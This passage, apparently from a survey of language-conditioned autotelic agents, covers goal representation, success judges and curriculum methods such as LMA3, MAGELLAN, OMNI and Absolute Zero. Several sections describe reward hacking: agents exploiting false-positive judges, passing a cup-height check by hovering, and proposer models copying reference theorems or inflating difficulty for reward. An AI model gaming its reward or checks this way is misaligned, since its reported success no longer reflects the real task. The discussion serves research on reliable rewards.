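The policy uses the embedding to filter the features of each object and of the hand. It converts the embedding into one weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, then multiplies each feature by its weight. For "grow red plant", the weights might keep type and colour and suppress features that don't matter. A single network processes each of the three filtered objects in turn. The policy adds up the results, and a final network turns the sum into a movement. Because the same network handles every object, the agent doesn't have to relearn a skill when the plant appears third in the list of objects instead of first.

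To judge success, a classifier gives each object i a score r_i between 0 and 1, using the object's features and the sentence embedding:

R(s, g) = 1 if r_i > 0.5 for at least one object, and 0 otherwise

If the three objects score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the agent counts the attempt as a success. The classifier learns from the partner's descriptions. Each sentence the partner says is an example of success for the final state it describes, and every other sentence the agent knows is an example of failure. The agent also uses the classifier for hindsight relabelling. It tests sentences against a stored state until it finds some that are true, so it doesn't need a separate captioner.

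At first the policy brought food and water to plants equally often, as it would for animals. The classifier had no examples of growing plants either, but it rewarded only water, and with practice the policy shifted towards water. The agent could learn something its partner had never described because the classifier generalised correctly. If the classifier had also accepted food, the agent would have kept bringing food to plants and counting those attempts as successes.

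### Four ways to judge success

A trained classifier like IMAGINE's can learn errors from its labels. If the partner forgets to mention a plant that grew, the classifier learns to reject that success. A similar error arises in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to separate an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes enter the training data as failures. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that this mislabeling significantly impedes learning in agents that follow instructions.

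Another method measures how similar a description of the agent's behaviour is to the goal. ELLM, an agent that practises goals suggested by a language model, compares the goal with a caption of what the agent did. Other systems skip the caption and compare the goal with an embedding of the video itself. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction.

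Instructions that share most of their words can ask for different outcomes, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", an example from *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested models that score how well a behaviour matches an instruction. It took matching pairs and altered them so that they no longer matched, for instance by reversing the behaviour, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two steps or cutting one step off. The models still gave many of the altered pairs high scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore collect much of its reward just for picking up the tool.

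A language model can also check whether the agent reached the goal by reading a record of the attempt. This works for almost any goal that can be put into words, but the model may count failed attempts as successes. *VLAW* (2026), which describes a method for training robots, uses a model that takes 16 frames of each attempt as input. Prompting it for a plain yes or no produced many false positives, so the researchers accepted an attempt only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

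Finally, a program can check the state directly. Its results are consistent, and anyone who reads code can inspect them, but it may accurately test the wrong condition. If a program tests whether a cup is at table height, a robot can pass by holding the cup in the air beside the table. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes such mismatches to variables that leave out important parts of the task.

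| Judge | Goals it can handle | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Those close to its training sentences | Rejects successes that its labels missed |
| Similarity to a caption or video | Those that the captioner or video model can distinguish | Accepts similar, incomplete or wrongly ordered behaviour |
| Language model | Almost any goal in words, given a readable record | Accepts failures too easily |
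| Program | Those that the available variables can express | Tests a condition that differs from the intended goal |

### How false positives corrupt the reward

A judge that is usually right about whether an agent reached its goal can still give mostly false rewards when success is rare. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's judgments with human labels on 100 attempts. The model accepted about 9% of the failures and rejected about 9% of the successes. Success was common in this sample, with 56 successful attempts, so only about 4 of the model's 55 rewards were false.

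An agent that is just starting on a hard goal succeeds much less often. With the same error rates, 1,000 attempts would give:

| True success rate | Genuine rewards | False rewards | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 455 | 45 | 9% |
| 10% | 91 | 81 | 47% |
| 2% | 18 | 88 | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 90 | 100% |

At a true success rate of 2%, the agent mostly learns from failures misjudged as successes. A judge that rejected 9% of successes but never accepted a failure would give it 18 rewards, all for real successes.

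If the errors were random, the agent could still learn given enough attempts, since a success would earn a reward 91% of the time and a failure only 9%. But a judge tends to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose it always marks holding water over a red plant, without releasing it, as a success. Growing the plant earns a reward only 91% of the time, so an agent that maximises reward will learn to hold the water instead. Its measured success rate will climb towards 100% while its true success rate falls to zero. A rule based on learning progress would then worsen the problem by choosing the goal more often.

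Huang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately and found that false positives lowered the agent's final score more than false negatives did. One reason is that their tasks have several steps, so an agent that gets credit for a step it hasn't completed moves on and later has to come back. They also found that agents rewarded by similarity often did worse than agents with only a novelty bonus. To address this, they replaced the graded similarity score with a yes-or-no reward and added a term that reduces the influence of unreliable signals.

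### LMA3: one language model in three roles

IMAGINE needs a partner to describe its behaviour, and can only invent goals by recombining the partner's words. In LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-3.5, to describe what the agent had done, propose new goals and judge success.

They tested LMA3 in CookingWorld, a kitchen that exists only as text. The agent reads a description of the room and picks a command such as "open fridge" from the 30 to 50 that are possible at that moment. An attempt lasts 25 steps, and the kitchen always starts in the same state. The environment provides no goals or rewards. Each attempt goes as follows:

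1. **Choose a goal.** For the first 4,000 attempts, the agent picks at random from goals it has already discovered. After that, a goal generator reads the previous attempt and up to 60 goals that the agent has reached. It writes a harder goal and breaks it into two to four subgoals from the list.
2. **Act.** The agent replays the commands it has stored for each subgoal. One time in five it cuts the last sequence short. It spends any remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it has rarely used.
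3. **Relabel.** A relabeller reads the record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it completed each one.
4. **Judge.** The reward function reads the same record and decides whether the agent achieved the main goal, the subgoals and the goals on the relabeller's list. This gives a second check on the relabeller, which may describe things that never happened.
5. **Store.** For each goal on the relabeller's list that passes the check, the agent saves the commands up to the point of success. If it already has a sequence for the goal, it keeps the shorter one.

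One of the generator's goals was to rearrange a yellow apple and a yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard. The four subgoals were to pick up each item and put each in the cupboard. The agent could already do all four separately, so the new goal only required combining them.

False positives are particularly harmful because the agent keeps the shorter sequence. If the judge wrongly accepts three commands as a way to cook a potato, they can replace a sequence of eight that works. The agent then repeats the failure whenever it needs a cooked potato.

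LMA3 discovered about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 attempts. Some were abstract, such as "waste food" or tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. The count overstates the number of different skills, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" are counted separately but describe the same act.

The researchers also wrote 69 goals that a person might care about in this kitchen, such as slicing a yellow potato, and didn't show them to LMA3. The agent learned a large fraction of them. When the researchers searched its past attempts with an exact, hand-written check, they found sequences that achieved 98% of the goals, but the relabeller had sometimes described other parts of the same attempts. An agent trained on those 69 goals from the start reached 100%.

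The goal generator made the discovered goals only slightly more diverse, and nearly all of its own goals involved preparing a meal, which the researchers attributed to the narrow environment. Changing the examples in the relabeller's prompt had a larger and more lasting effect. Replacing examples such as "roast a white onion" with ones such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient" led the agent to more varied and abstract goals. Diversity dropped sharply when the prompts no longer asked the model to reason before answering. A few lines of human text can therefore strongly affect which goals such an agent discovers.

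LMA3 is better evidence about inventing goals than about learning skills. Its policy is a table of recorded commands, which works only because the kitchen never changes. Cost was one reason for this design. The experiments made 550,000 calls to the language model, which cost about $4,400, and a single run with a large neural policy would have cost an estimated $22,400.

Using text also meant that LMA3 did not have to interpret images. In 2023, even the best models that handled both images and text needed extra training before they could judge success in a particular environment. VLAW still gave its judge such training in 2026, although that judge was a small model.

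### Skills first, language second

Infants pursue goals before they can talk. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) presents DECSTR, an agent that likewise first masters goals that involve no language, and then learns which of them a sentence refers to.

DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm and three coloured blocks. It represents a scene by nine yes-or-no facts, three for whether each pair of blocks is close together and six for whether each block is above each of the others. Of the 512 combinations, 35 are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids. A goal is one of these combinations, and the agent rewards itself when the scene matches all nine facts.

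The agent can choose only combinations it has already seen. It sorts them into five groups by when it discovered them, and picks group i with a probability proportional to

(1 − C_i) · |LP_i|

where C_i is its recent success rate on the group and LP_i is its learning progress. Suppose the success rate has risen by 0.1 in two groups, to 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. Their weights are 0.01 and 0.07, so the agent picks the weaker group seven times as often. In this way DECSTR learned to reach all 35 combinations. It had some help from a simulated partner, which sometimes began an attempt with blocks already stacked or with a block in the gripper.

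Once the agent has learned the skills, the partner starts describing one change in each attempt the agent makes at its own goals, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". This produces 5,000 examples, each with a starting combination, a sentence and a final combination. A generative network learns from these examples to produce final combinations that fit a given start and sentence.

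The network turns a sentence into a set of possible goals. To put the red block close to the green one, the agent can push them together, build a pyramid or make a pile. If one attempt fails, it can sample another goal from the set. When two sentences are joined by "and", it can take the goals that their sets share, and when they are joined by "or", it can merge the sets.

In tests that included sentences withheld from training, at least 93% of the generated goals matched the sentence. DECSTR carried out 89% of single instructions on the first try and 99% within five tries. Akakzia and colleagues compared it with an agent that had a perfect reward function and, like IMAGINE, took the sentence itself as its goal. That agent succeeded 76% of the time however many tries it had, because it never learned to stack blocks.

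The nine facts matter as much as the order of learning. When Akakzia and colleagues replaced them with target coordinates for the blocks, the agent mastered the 35 arrangements in 708,000 attempts instead of 1,238,000. But without the facts, which divide scenes in the same way the sentences do, its language network learned poorly, and none of the goals it generated were correct for sentences that weren't in its training data.

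But the researchers chose those facts, and their choice limits what language can add. DECSTR has no way to represent "put red to the left of green", so no sentence can give it that goal. Language in DECSTR mainly lets people ask for skills that the agent acquired without language, whereas in IMAGINE it produces goals that the agent has never achieved.

### Goals written as code

DECSTR's goals describe how a scene should look at the end, but many human goals also depend on how someone gets there. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture. They then translated 98 of these games by hand into a small programming language.

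Each program lists the events that matter and gives a rule for scoring them. An interpreter steps through a record of someone playing and tracks how far each event has progressed. For a throw into a bin, it might wait until the player holds a ball, then until the ball is in flight, and then until it comes to rest in the bin. A ball that was in the bin from the start scores nothing. The interpreter didn't cover a few rare conditions, and for these the researchers preferred to miss a real success rather than count a false one.

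Writing a goal as code requires decisions that a sentence leaves open. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 more goals in a game where players launch a ball. One player's goal was to land the ball in a grey basket for 10 points, with a 2-point bonus for breaking a box. The program checks the ball's position at the end of the shot, so a ball that bounces into the basket and out again doesn't count. A shot that breaks three boxes on its way to the basket scores 16 if each box counts and 12 if only the first one does, and the programming language has a different counting operator for each rule.

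Programs are also easy to recombine. In the bedroom games, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of those people used, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues built a generator that learns to tell human games from randomly damaged copies, then repeatedly alters and recombines programs and keeps the ones that look most human. When 100 people rated a sample of games, generated games that resembled human games in their main features were rated as highly as the human ones. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented seemed less human-like and less fun, often because their parts didn't fit together. The researchers suggest that artificial agents could practise such goals, but they didn't train any on them.

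Code can express fewer goals than language can. Davidson and colleagues don't see an obvious way to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They also left out six games whose descriptions were unclear or incomplete, so their 98 successful translations don't show that code can capture whatever people say. LMA3's judge can assess "waste food" without a definition of waste, but a program needs one, as well as variables that record what happened to the food.

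Language models now do much of the translation. In the ball-launching study, a model drafted each program, and the researchers checked it and corrected it where necessary. The 2026 survey describes systems for robots that turn an instruction into reward code. One of these, Eureka, revises the code based on training results. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes reward programs for humanoid robots that divide a task into stages, each with its own reward and completion condition. A stage can continue until its condition is met, run out of time, or send the robot back to an earlier stage. The code therefore specifies the order of the stages, which similarity scores often miss.

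Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* that defining every goal as maximising future reward is too simple, both for people who give goals to machines and for agents that set their own. A program that computes reward still outputs a number, but a person can read and change the parts of the goal in its code.

### Inheriting goals from a culture

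An agent in a kitchen could pursue countless goals, such as moving a potato three centimetres to the left, but most would interest nobody. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue that agents need language partly because it conveys the goals people have found worth pursuing.

The argument draws on Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who held that higher mental abilities begin as social interactions. A parent describes what a child is doing, suggests what to try next and breaks a hard task into steps. The child starts to do the same aloud, and later silently. Vygotsky called this internalisation.

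Colas and colleagues apply the idea to agents in two stages. An agent first learns from people's language, which groups different things under one word and shows what people pay attention to. It then learns to produce such language, so that it can describe its behaviour and propose its own goals without a partner. Large language models offer a shortcut, because their training text contains much about human customs and interests. The researchers call them imperfect cultural models, and LMA3 puts this proposal into practice. One of its goals, putting the knife in the cutlery drawer, makes sense because people keep knives there.

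One objection is that an agent whose goals are proposed by a language model trained on human text seems to be carrying out other people's wishes indirectly. Colas and colleagues partly agree, since they don't consider an agent autonomous if it still needs outside language after training. They think internalisation solves the problem, because the agent then generates the language itself.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* questions the standard of autonomy behind the objection. An agent that ignored everyone else would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so Sigaud and colleagues count an agent as autonomous if it is autotelic. Children get many of their goals from adults and still make them their own. The paper cites evidence that when children play freely with a toy before an adult demonstrates it, they develop their own interests, which the adult can then build on.

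This reply works if the agent does something of its own with the goals it inherits. A child who learns about chess from a parent can find it boring and stop. DECSTR does something similar in a simpler way. People picked the nine facts, but the agent uses its own success rates to choose what to practise. The agent in LMA3 has much less influence over its goals. The same language model proposes the goals, describes the results and determines what counts as success, while the agent contributes its past attempts and a list of what it can do. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues suggest adding measures such as learning progress, which would give the agent's own experience more influence.

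Cultural knowledge can help an agent, for example by letting it look for a knife in the kitchen first, but it can also mislead. The long-held belief that the Sun circles the Earth delayed the acceptance of a better theory. Language models also introduce false information and harmful stereotypes. Colas, Karch and colleagues therefore want agents to test what they inherit by experiment and revise their cultural models accordingly. LMA3 can't do this because its experience in the kitchen doesn't change its language model.

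## How does an agent decide which language goal to practise?

An agent that can turn almost any sentence into a goal has to ignore most sentences, because even a tiny vocabulary produces more goals than the agent could ever try. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built a text-only world called Little-Zoo, where a goal combines an instruction such as "grow lion" with a scene of four objects. Two verbs and 25 items give 2 × 25⁵ goals, or about 19.5 million.

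About 92% of these goals are impossible. To grow, a baby lion needs a grown herbivore, the herbivore needs a grown plant, and the plant needs water. "Grow lion" is therefore possible only when the scene consists of a baby lion, a baby herbivore, a seed and water. Other goals are possible but pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations.

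An agent that chose goals by learning progress, the change in its success rate on a goal, would avoid both impossible and mastered goals, but it would first have to measure its success rate on each one. With 25,000 goals, testing each goal once after every 1,000 practice attempts would add 25 test attempts for each practice attempt.

A method that needs less computation updates a goal's success rate only when the agent practises that goal, so it misses transfer between goals. An agent that learns to grow carrots has probably become better at growing tomatoes, but its recorded success rate for tomatoes stays the same. Many systems group goals by hand, which helps, but this treats progress in one group as having no effect on the others and hides differences within a group.

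### MAGELLAN: predicting progress from a goal's wording

MAGELLAN learns to predict the agent's success rate from the text of a goal, so practice on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals. The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, which reads the goal and the scene and chooses actions. MAGELLAN uses a second version of the same model, with its own trainable weights, as a competence estimator. It repeats four steps:

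1. **Predict success.** The estimator reads the instruction and the scene. A small network turns the language model's internal representation of this text into C(g), the predicted probability that the agent will achieve goal g.
2. **Estimate progress.** MAGELLAN stores the last 100 versions of the estimator's weights. It runs the newest and oldest versions on the same goal and takes the absolute difference, |LP(g)| = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|.
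3. **Choose a goal.** With probability 1 − ε, the agent picks a goal in proportion to |LP|. Otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. The value of ε falls from 1 to 0.2 early in training.
4. **Practise and update.** The agent attempts the goal and stores the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimator trains on the latest 5,000 outcomes, with more weight on recent ones.

The estimator learns by reducing a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

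loss = −[r · log C(g) + (1 − r) · log(1 − C(g))]

If the estimator predicts a 20% chance of success, its loss is 1.61 when the agent succeeds and 0.22 when the agent fails, so unexpected outcomes change the estimator most.

Suppose the old weights predict a 20% chance of success at "grow carrot" and the new weights predict 45%, so the learning progress is 0.25. Even if the agent has never tried "grow tomato", the same two sets of weights might predict 18% and 40% for that goal, a learning progress of 0.22. The agent would then be almost as likely to practise growing tomatoes as carrots. A method that tracked each goal separately would still estimate zero progress on tomatoes.

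The language model's original representation of the text isn't good enough for this. When Gaven and colleagues kept it fixed, their agents got no further than growing plants. When the agent and the estimator shared one set of trainable weights, the agents learned to grow herbivores but not carnivores.

### Results in Little-Zoo

The main test used a sample of 25,000 goals. About 80% were impossible, 16% were to grasp something, 3.2% to grow a plant, 0.7% to grow a herbivore and 0.1% to grow a carnivore. The sample included fewer impossible goals than the full space because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find anything learnable.

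Agents trained for 500,000 attempts, with eight random seeds for each method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach at least 90% success in every category. Agents that tracked each goal separately tended to get stuck on one type of goal before moving to the next, and never mastered growing carnivores.

Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agents had never practised. The table gives the average error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

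| Type of unseen goal | MAGELLAN | Per-goal tracking | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Per-goal tracking predicts a success rate of zero for every new goal. This is correct for carnivores only because the agents that used it never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated their agents' success on new carnivore goals. These results are only indirect evidence about learning progress. MAGELLAN estimates progress by subtracting one prediction from another, made with older or newer weights, so an error that is the same in both cancels out.

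Agents with expert-defined groups still learned faster than agents with MAGELLAN. The experts had sorted the goals into four groups of possible goals and one group containing all the impossible ones. When an agent with these groups explores at random, it picks a group first, so one choice in five is a carnivore goal. When an agent with MAGELLAN explores at random, only about one choice in a thousand is a carnivore goal, and four in five are impossible. The experts' sorting therefore gives the agent a great deal of help, and Gaven and colleagues note that the expert-group method would fail completely if the groups mixed possible and impossible goals.

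The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was already making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals and did as well as the expert groups. If the agent wasn't making progress on anything, it found the next learnable goals sooner with the expert groups. MAGELLAN follows progress well once it starts, but relies on random choices to find it first.

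MAGELLAN's representations also captured some of the reasons why goals were impossible. For example, they placed goals that were impossible for lack of water near one another, even when the instructions differed. However, Little-Zoo is a simple world. The same action always has the same effect, the environment detects success without error, and the agent chooses goals from a fixed list.

### HERAKLES: turning mastered goals into skills

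Even a perfect estimate of learning progress is little help if the remaining goals take so many steps that the agent never achieves them by chance, because its success rate, and therefore its measured progress, stays at zero. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting an agent use the goals it has mastered as single steps towards harder ones.

HERAKLES has two policies. The high-level policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters that takes a description of the scene as input and picks a subgoal. The low-level policy is a much smaller network that takes an image as input and carries out the subgoal through basic actions, such as moving one square. At first, the low-level policy can reliably achieve only subgoals that are themselves basic actions.

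When the two policies together achieve a goal, the agent joins all the basic actions into one record and labels it with that goal. The low-level policy trains on this record until it can achieve the goal without help, a process called compilation. It also trains on the record of each subgoal, which keeps it from losing older skills.

Suppose an agent needs 40 basic actions to gather wood and place a table. Before compilation, the language model has to guide the agent through much of that sequence. Afterwards, "place table" is a single choice, and making a wooden pickaxe might take three: place the table, collect more wood and make the pickaxe.

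The language model should see only skills that are likely to work. A competence estimator like MAGELLAN's predicts C(o, g), the chance that the low-level policy can achieve goal g given the current observation o. Each goal then appears on the language model's list of options with probability

max(C(o, g), ε)

A skill with a 90% chance of success appears nine times out of ten. A skill the agent hasn't learned still appears occasionally, because otherwise the low-level policy would never practise it.

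Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals and 250,000 training steps. The other methods improved faster at first but stalled once they had learned the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving. HERAKLES got as far as making a stone pickaxe, but BOSS, a method that chains together skills learned from demonstrations, got only as far as placing a table.

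HERAKLES also handled repetition well. It succeeded 91% of the time on the unseen goal of collecting four pieces of wood, compared with 55% for BOSS and 7% for POAD, a language-model agent restricted to basic actions. But POAD made a wooden pickaxe 75% of the time and HERAKLES only 47%. On the unseen goal of making a wooden sword, HERAKLES succeeded 40% of the time and BOSS 33%, a small gap given how much HERAKLES's results varied across its five runs.

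All these agents used MAGELLAN to choose their goals, so the comparison tests how they reused skills, not how they selected goals. The researchers supplied the goals and suggest combining HERAKLES with a system that generates goals.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Learning progress can't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one. An agent that is learning to collect six pieces of wood is probably also getting better at collecting seven, eight and nine, and all these goals will compete for its practice time. OMNI, short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, uses a language model to filter out these trivial variations.

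OMNI first gives each goal a weight based on learning progress. Given the goals the agent already does well, a language model then predicts which of the others a person would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each goal it predicts would be boring by 0.001, and the agent picks each goal with a probability proportional to its final weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter with 15 interesting goals, 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 types of instruction, and a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of goals. The table shows the median number of goals learned over ten runs:

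| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting goals only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring goals | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A goal counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, filtering by interest also helped agents learn more of the boring goals, although they had rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that has learned to gather wood for a pickaxe can also collect seven pieces of wood.

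The language model did almost as well as a judge that knew exactly which goals the researchers had labelled interesting. But the boring goals in the main Crafter test were copies of the interesting ones with a different number. Zhang and colleagues also tried synonyms and combinations of known goals, with similar results. Spotting such repeats is much easier than judging whether a new skill is worth learning. In the kitchen, the language model also proposed the goals, while the other methods received randomly generated ones, so part of its advantage came from better proposals.

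*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment as well as the goal. The system keeps an archive of goals that its agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads a few similar entries and proposes a new goal, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. In another query, a language model compares the proposal with the closest goals in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting enough. If an agent trains on the goal and fails, the system can revise the code and try again.

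The archive lets new goals build on old ones. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later goals with platforms did not include pushing. In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, agents learned 16 goals and failed at 6, and the interest check rejected 1.

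Those 16 successes depend on code that the language model wrote, and in a study with 50 people the success tests agreed with human judgments only 72.7% of the time. Removing the interest judgments made the goals less diverse. The full system also scored higher on the number of new and interesting goals learned, but a language model decided which goals were interesting, which favours a system that already uses such judgments to filter goals. A longer run of 200 proposals involved no training and assumed that agents could learn every goal.

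Zhang and colleagues expect problems from training a goal generator to satisfy a model of human interest. The generator could learn to produce goals that score well but that people wouldn't find interesting. OMNI avoids much of this risk because it only prompts its language model and doesn't train it on judgments of interest.

### Absolute Zero: rewarding problems that are hard but solvable

Other systems do train the part that proposes goals. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train one language model to propose problems and to solve them. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Each problem is a goal for the language model, and Python serves as the goal-achievement function.

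The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

| Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 |

Without the exception for s = 0, impossible problems would get the highest reward. With it, the highest reward goes to the hardest problems that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The formula also doesn't measure whether the solver is improving, though Zhao and colleagues write of maximising learning progress.

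The model started from one program that returns its input, and used no human-written problems. The version built on a coding model improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model of its kind, which was trained on problems people had collected, scored 1.8 points lower.

The proposer's reward contributed little to this improvement. In a test on a related model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average score only from 46.8% to 45.4%, while not showing it examples of its earlier problems lowered the score to 43.8%. Encouraging the proposer to write different problems therefore mattered more than rewarding it for difficulty.

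*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that proposes and solves optimisation problems. Average accuracy was 75.1% without training the proposer and 69.1% without training the solver. Training the proposer with a yes-or-no reward gave 76.7%, only slightly better than not training it.

### Why difficulty is not enough

Rewarding difficulty can also fail over time. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that in long training runs proposers learn to write artificially complex problems that earn a high reward but don't help the solver. Another system, R-Zero, trains separate models to propose and solve problems, and rewards the proposer when the solver's answers are uncertain. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds.

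Bailey and colleagues add a third role, a guide that scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to theorems the solver hasn't yet proved. Like OMNI, the guide judges quality, but here the target is a particular set of theorems. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had proved more theorems in this set than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each.

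*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of how useful a problem would be for training. Training on a problem changes the solver's weights in a certain direction, which its gradient describes. The method compares this direction with the one that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems:

r = cos(gradient for the proposed problem, gradient for the reference problems)

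The reward is close to 1 when practising the proposed problem would change the solver in much the same way as practising the reference problems. Unlike MAGELLAN, which uses past improvement, this method estimates future improvement. It is still limited to problems that the solver sometimes gets right.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. In the same experiments, a run with no proposer reward scored 48.0% on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7% average with the difficulty reward, but its coding score was lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.9%.

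The proposer can also exploit the new reward. For theorem proving, the researchers showed the proposer the reference theorem, and the proposer learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the problems eligible for a reward were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying, and the solver then proved as many theorems as it had with the difficulty reward in 40% less computing time.

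### When the rules choose different goals

Suppose an agent in Crafter can practise three goals. It is quickly getting better at collecting seven pieces of wood, and more slowly at making a stone pickaxe. The third goal is to find a diamond right beside its starting point, which depends entirely on the map and happens 10% of the time. The table applies plain learning progress, OMNI's filter and Absolute Zero's difficulty formula to these goals:

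| Goal | Success rate | Chance under learning progress | Chance with OMNI's filter | Difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 7 wood | 0.40 → 0.60 | 80% | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.20 → 0.25 | 20% | 99.6% | 0.75 |
| Find a diamond beside the start | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

An agent guided by learning progress would favour the wood goal, because it is improving fastest there. OMNI's filter would steer the agent towards the pickaxe goal instead, because it classes the wood goal as a repeat of a simpler one. The difficulty formula gives the highest reward for finding the diamond, even though that depends on luck, which practice can't improve.

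Absolute Zero excludes programs with random results, but the solver can still get answers right by luck. A program might scramble several long numbers and output a single digit. A solver that can only guess would be right about 10% of the time, so the proposer would get a reward of about 0.9 no matter how little the solver learned from the problem.

All three rules ignore goals that the agent has never achieved, except when exploring at random. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) show how this can be a mistake in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*. They trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game *StarCraft*. One team lost every match, but a recording showed that it had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last remaining enemy. A model that could interpret video selected the same battle for further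 training, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers picked out this single example, but they also found that the model chose more useful battles when it had the recordings than when it had only text. Even a lightweight video model could detect that the team was close to winning, which the team's 0% win rate didn't show.

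## Does stating goals in language improve exploration?

Researchers can test whether language helps an agent explore by adding language to a method that works without it and comparing the two versions. Mu and colleagues did this with AMIGo, in which a teacher network proposes target squares on a grid, and with NovelD, which rewards steps from familiar to unfamiliar states. L-AMIGo's goals are sentences, whereas L-NovelD has no goals and rewards the agent for reaching states whose descriptions are new. Much of the evidence that language helps exploration comes from methods like L-NovelD, which use language to measure novelty rather than to define goals.

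### L-AMIGo and L-NovelD

Both methods need an annotator, a program in the environment that outputs a short message, such as "you kill the minotaur!", when something happens. The messages are always true but rarely useful. MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, has 652 possible messages, and an agent needs only 6 to 12 of them to finish a task.

L-AMIGo's teacher proposes one message as the goal, and the student network earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a state with exactly that message. The teacher doesn't know at the start which messages exist, so it keeps a list of the ones the student has triggered. It also has to avoid goals such as "go to the red door" in a maze without a red door. It therefore picks goal g in state s with a probability proportional to

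p_ground(g | s) · p_policy(g | s)

The policy network, p_policy, is trained with the same reward as AMIGo's teacher and learns which goals are hard enough. The grounding network, p_ground, estimates whether a goal is possible in this maze. It learns by predicting the first message the student triggers in each attempt. If p_policy is 0.5 for the red door and 0.25 for "pick up the key", and p_ground is 0.1 for the door and 0.8 for the key, the products are 0.05 and 0.2, so the teacher is four times as likely to propose the key.

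L-NovelD keeps NovelD's bonus for new states and adds the same kind of bonus for new messages, with a weight λ:

r_int = NovelD(states) + λ · NovelD(messages)

An agent that walks down an unexplored corridor receives a bonus for reaching new states. If it also finds a key there, it receives an additional bonus for the message about the key.

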